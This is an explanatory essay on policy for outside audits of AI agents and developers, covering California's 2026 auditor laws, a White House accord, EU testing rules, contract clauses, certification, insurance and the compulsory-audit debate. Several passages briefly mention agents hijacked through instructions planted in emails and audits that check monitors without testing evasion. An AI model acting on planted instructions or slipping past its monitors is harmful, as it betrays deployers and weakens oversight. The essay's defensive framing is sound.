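California passed two further laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors instead of developers. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. An approved organisation may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. OpenAI's payments to its testers already meet this fee condition.

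Nobody has to hire an approved organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive to hire one is that, if an AI system causes harm, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A vendor with such an audit should be in a better position than one with only its own test results. Approved organisations must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to publish their findings about any particular product.

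AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only those on it may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a business could still hire an unregistered red team to attack its email assistant for its own reasons.

Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months after the audit, but legislators replaced that rule with the weaker one. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the requirements because their profession already regulates them.

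### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. The agreement creates no legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

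Under the Accord, the outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a monitor is running and raises alerts without trying to get an attack past it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or method, so each company can choose its own.

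Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells such assessments and would benefit from strict entry requirements, but she is right that the two-page Accord leaves out both definitions.

The White House has since added deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the first deadline with the embedded evaluators they already have. But an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against.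 If the company asks the auditor to help write them, the auditor will later be reviewing its own work, one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

### Why most agents fall outside these rules

The state laws apply only to very large developers and mainly cover catastrophes. To count as catastrophic under California's law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most businesses could lose all their files to a hijacked agent without meeting that threshold.

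The laws also focus on the model rather than on what the deployer connects to it. A developer has the same duties whether a deployer's assistant can only read a public calendar or can also open private files and pay invoices. The deployer has no duty in either case under the rules in the table.

Older laws fill part of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to have a process for regularly testing their security measures, where the risk warrants it. That should include testing an agent with access to customers' emails, but the organisation can do the testing itself and decide how thorough to be.

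EU rules for financial companies, known as DORA, deal more directly with who should test. Selected companies must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. A company may use its own testers, but it must use outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use them. The rules could cover an AI agent that performs an important function at a bank, though they were not written for AI agents. They are also a useful precedent for combining in-house testing with required outside testing.

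### Questionnaires and penetration-test clauses

A business that buys an agent can demand evidence of security even where no law requires it. It usually starts with a security questionnaire that the vendor answers before the sale. In-house test results and platform reports both count as evidence, because the vendor answers from its own records and the buyer rarely checks. The answers become more reliable if the contract makes the vendor liable for false ones.

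If a buyer asks "Do you test for prompt injection?", a vendor that once ran a fixed list of old attacks can truthfully answer yes. The buyer would learn more by asking for a full record of the latest test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises companies that depend on AI tools to raise safety testing and incident reporting with their vendors now, because both are likely to shape future contracts.

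A penetration-test clause typically goes further by requiring the vendor to hire an outside firm, often once a year, and to share at least a summary of the results. An in-house or platform-generated report does not satisfy a clause that specifies an independent tester. But a conventional penetration test may examine the vendor's network and website without checking how the agent responds to an instruction planted in an email. HubSpot's unpublished outside test of its Breeze platform may have been limited in this way. The clause therefore needs to specify tests for indirect prompt injection and misuse of the agent's permissions.

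Even a well-written contract clause covers only the vendor's standard set-up. A buyer that adds its own tools needs the right to attack the agent in its own account, and the model's developer may also have to agree. The buyer can also ask to be told about faults that the tester discovers later, as the SC Media column proposed after the 2026 incidents.

### Certification

A certificate saves each customer from judging the evidence alone. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offer it together with SOC 2, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security and related matters. According to Desai, the combined package includes quarterly technical tests of the agents.

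The two halves treat a company's own evidence differently. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant inspects samples of the company's records, so logs from an agent platform can help show that a test ran before every release, but not that the attacks were any good. The technical tests are meant to provide that evidence, and a platform's report would be a poor substitute for them.

Testing quarterly instead of annually cuts the average time between when a flaw appears and the next test from six months to about six weeks, but most versions of an agent that changes every week still go untested.

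A certificate for an agent also has to rely on evidence about the underlying model, which usually comes from another company. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The foundation plans to write common assessment criteria for models, infrastructure and applications so that outside assessors can reuse each other's evidence. Deployers would then not each have to retest the same model, but customers should check that the criteria also cover the permissions a deployer adds.

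### Insurance

An insurer has a better reason than most certifiers to want an honest test, because it pays when the agent fails. At first, it usually relies on what the customer states on an application form, so in-house and platform evidence is acceptable. However, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim if the customer misdescribed its safeguards.

Suppose a company has a 3% chance each year of losing $2 million to a hijacked agent, which is an expected loss of $60,000. If the chance is only 1% for agents that pass a serious outside test, the expected loss falls to $20,000. An insurer could then offer a discount of up to $40,000, which might pay for the test.

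Insurers would struggle to tell whether tested agents are safer than untested ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between annual claim rates of 3% and 1%, an insurer would need a year of claims data from about 760 policies in each group. Agents are too new for most insurers to have such data, and they change so fast that last year's claims may be a poor guide to current risk. One attack can also work on many companies' agents, so an insurer could face hundreds of claims at once.

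Some insurers would rather not cover these losses. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want public buyers to require leading AI developers to have explicit cover for AI risks and undergo audits, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which would gain from such rules. But quick decisions on exclusions would help every deployer, because a company needs to know whether its policy covers a hijacked agent before it can sensibly decide how much to spend on testing the agent.

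### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that publishing more information isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues say developers have good reason to keep many security details confidential, so somebody has to inspect them on the public's behalf. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work.

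Compulsory audits also treat competitors equally. Under a voluntary system, a developer that invites outside testers pays for their access and risks an embarrassing report, while a rival that refuses avoids both. Voluntary testing has been uneven for years, which suggests that the most reluctant companies will not take part unless they have to.

Opponents worry about cost and about what an audit would measure. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, said lawmakers first need to decide which standards auditors would apply, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He also warned that different rules in each state would impose heavy costs on small businesses, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

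According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't help much in judging the cost of audits.

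The cost of an audit looks small for the companies Illinois covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million. For a firm with annual revenue of $2 million, the same audit would take 15% to 30%. Testing one simple agent should cost much less, but Schruers is right that a rule designed for the largest developers could ruin a small one.

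There are also too few auditors to support a duty to audit every business agent. The Illinois audit covers only a few large companies, and they have until 2028 to prepare. But if 10,000 agents each needed two weeks of one expert's time a year, the work would occupy about 435 people full-time, roughly the whole specialist workforce that now evaluates the leading models. Firms would meet the demand by hiring people who lack the skills to attack an agent and can only fill in a checklist.

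Audits can become a box-ticking exercise even for the largest developers. If an audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, the company has an incentive to make vague promises, since "appropriate adversarial testing" is easier to prove than an attack success rate below 1%. Legally required audits can also be dishonest, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. At the same debate, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his state was considering compulsory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

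Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with weak audits by creating a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This seems worth doing before many more companies face compulsory audits. The case for outside audits of the largest developers is already strong, but Illinois's law would achieve more if it also set a minimum for what each framework must promise.

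Congress could change the state rules before the first Illinois audit. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits. In November, one of its sponsors released an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators but override some state laws on outside evaluation. None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.
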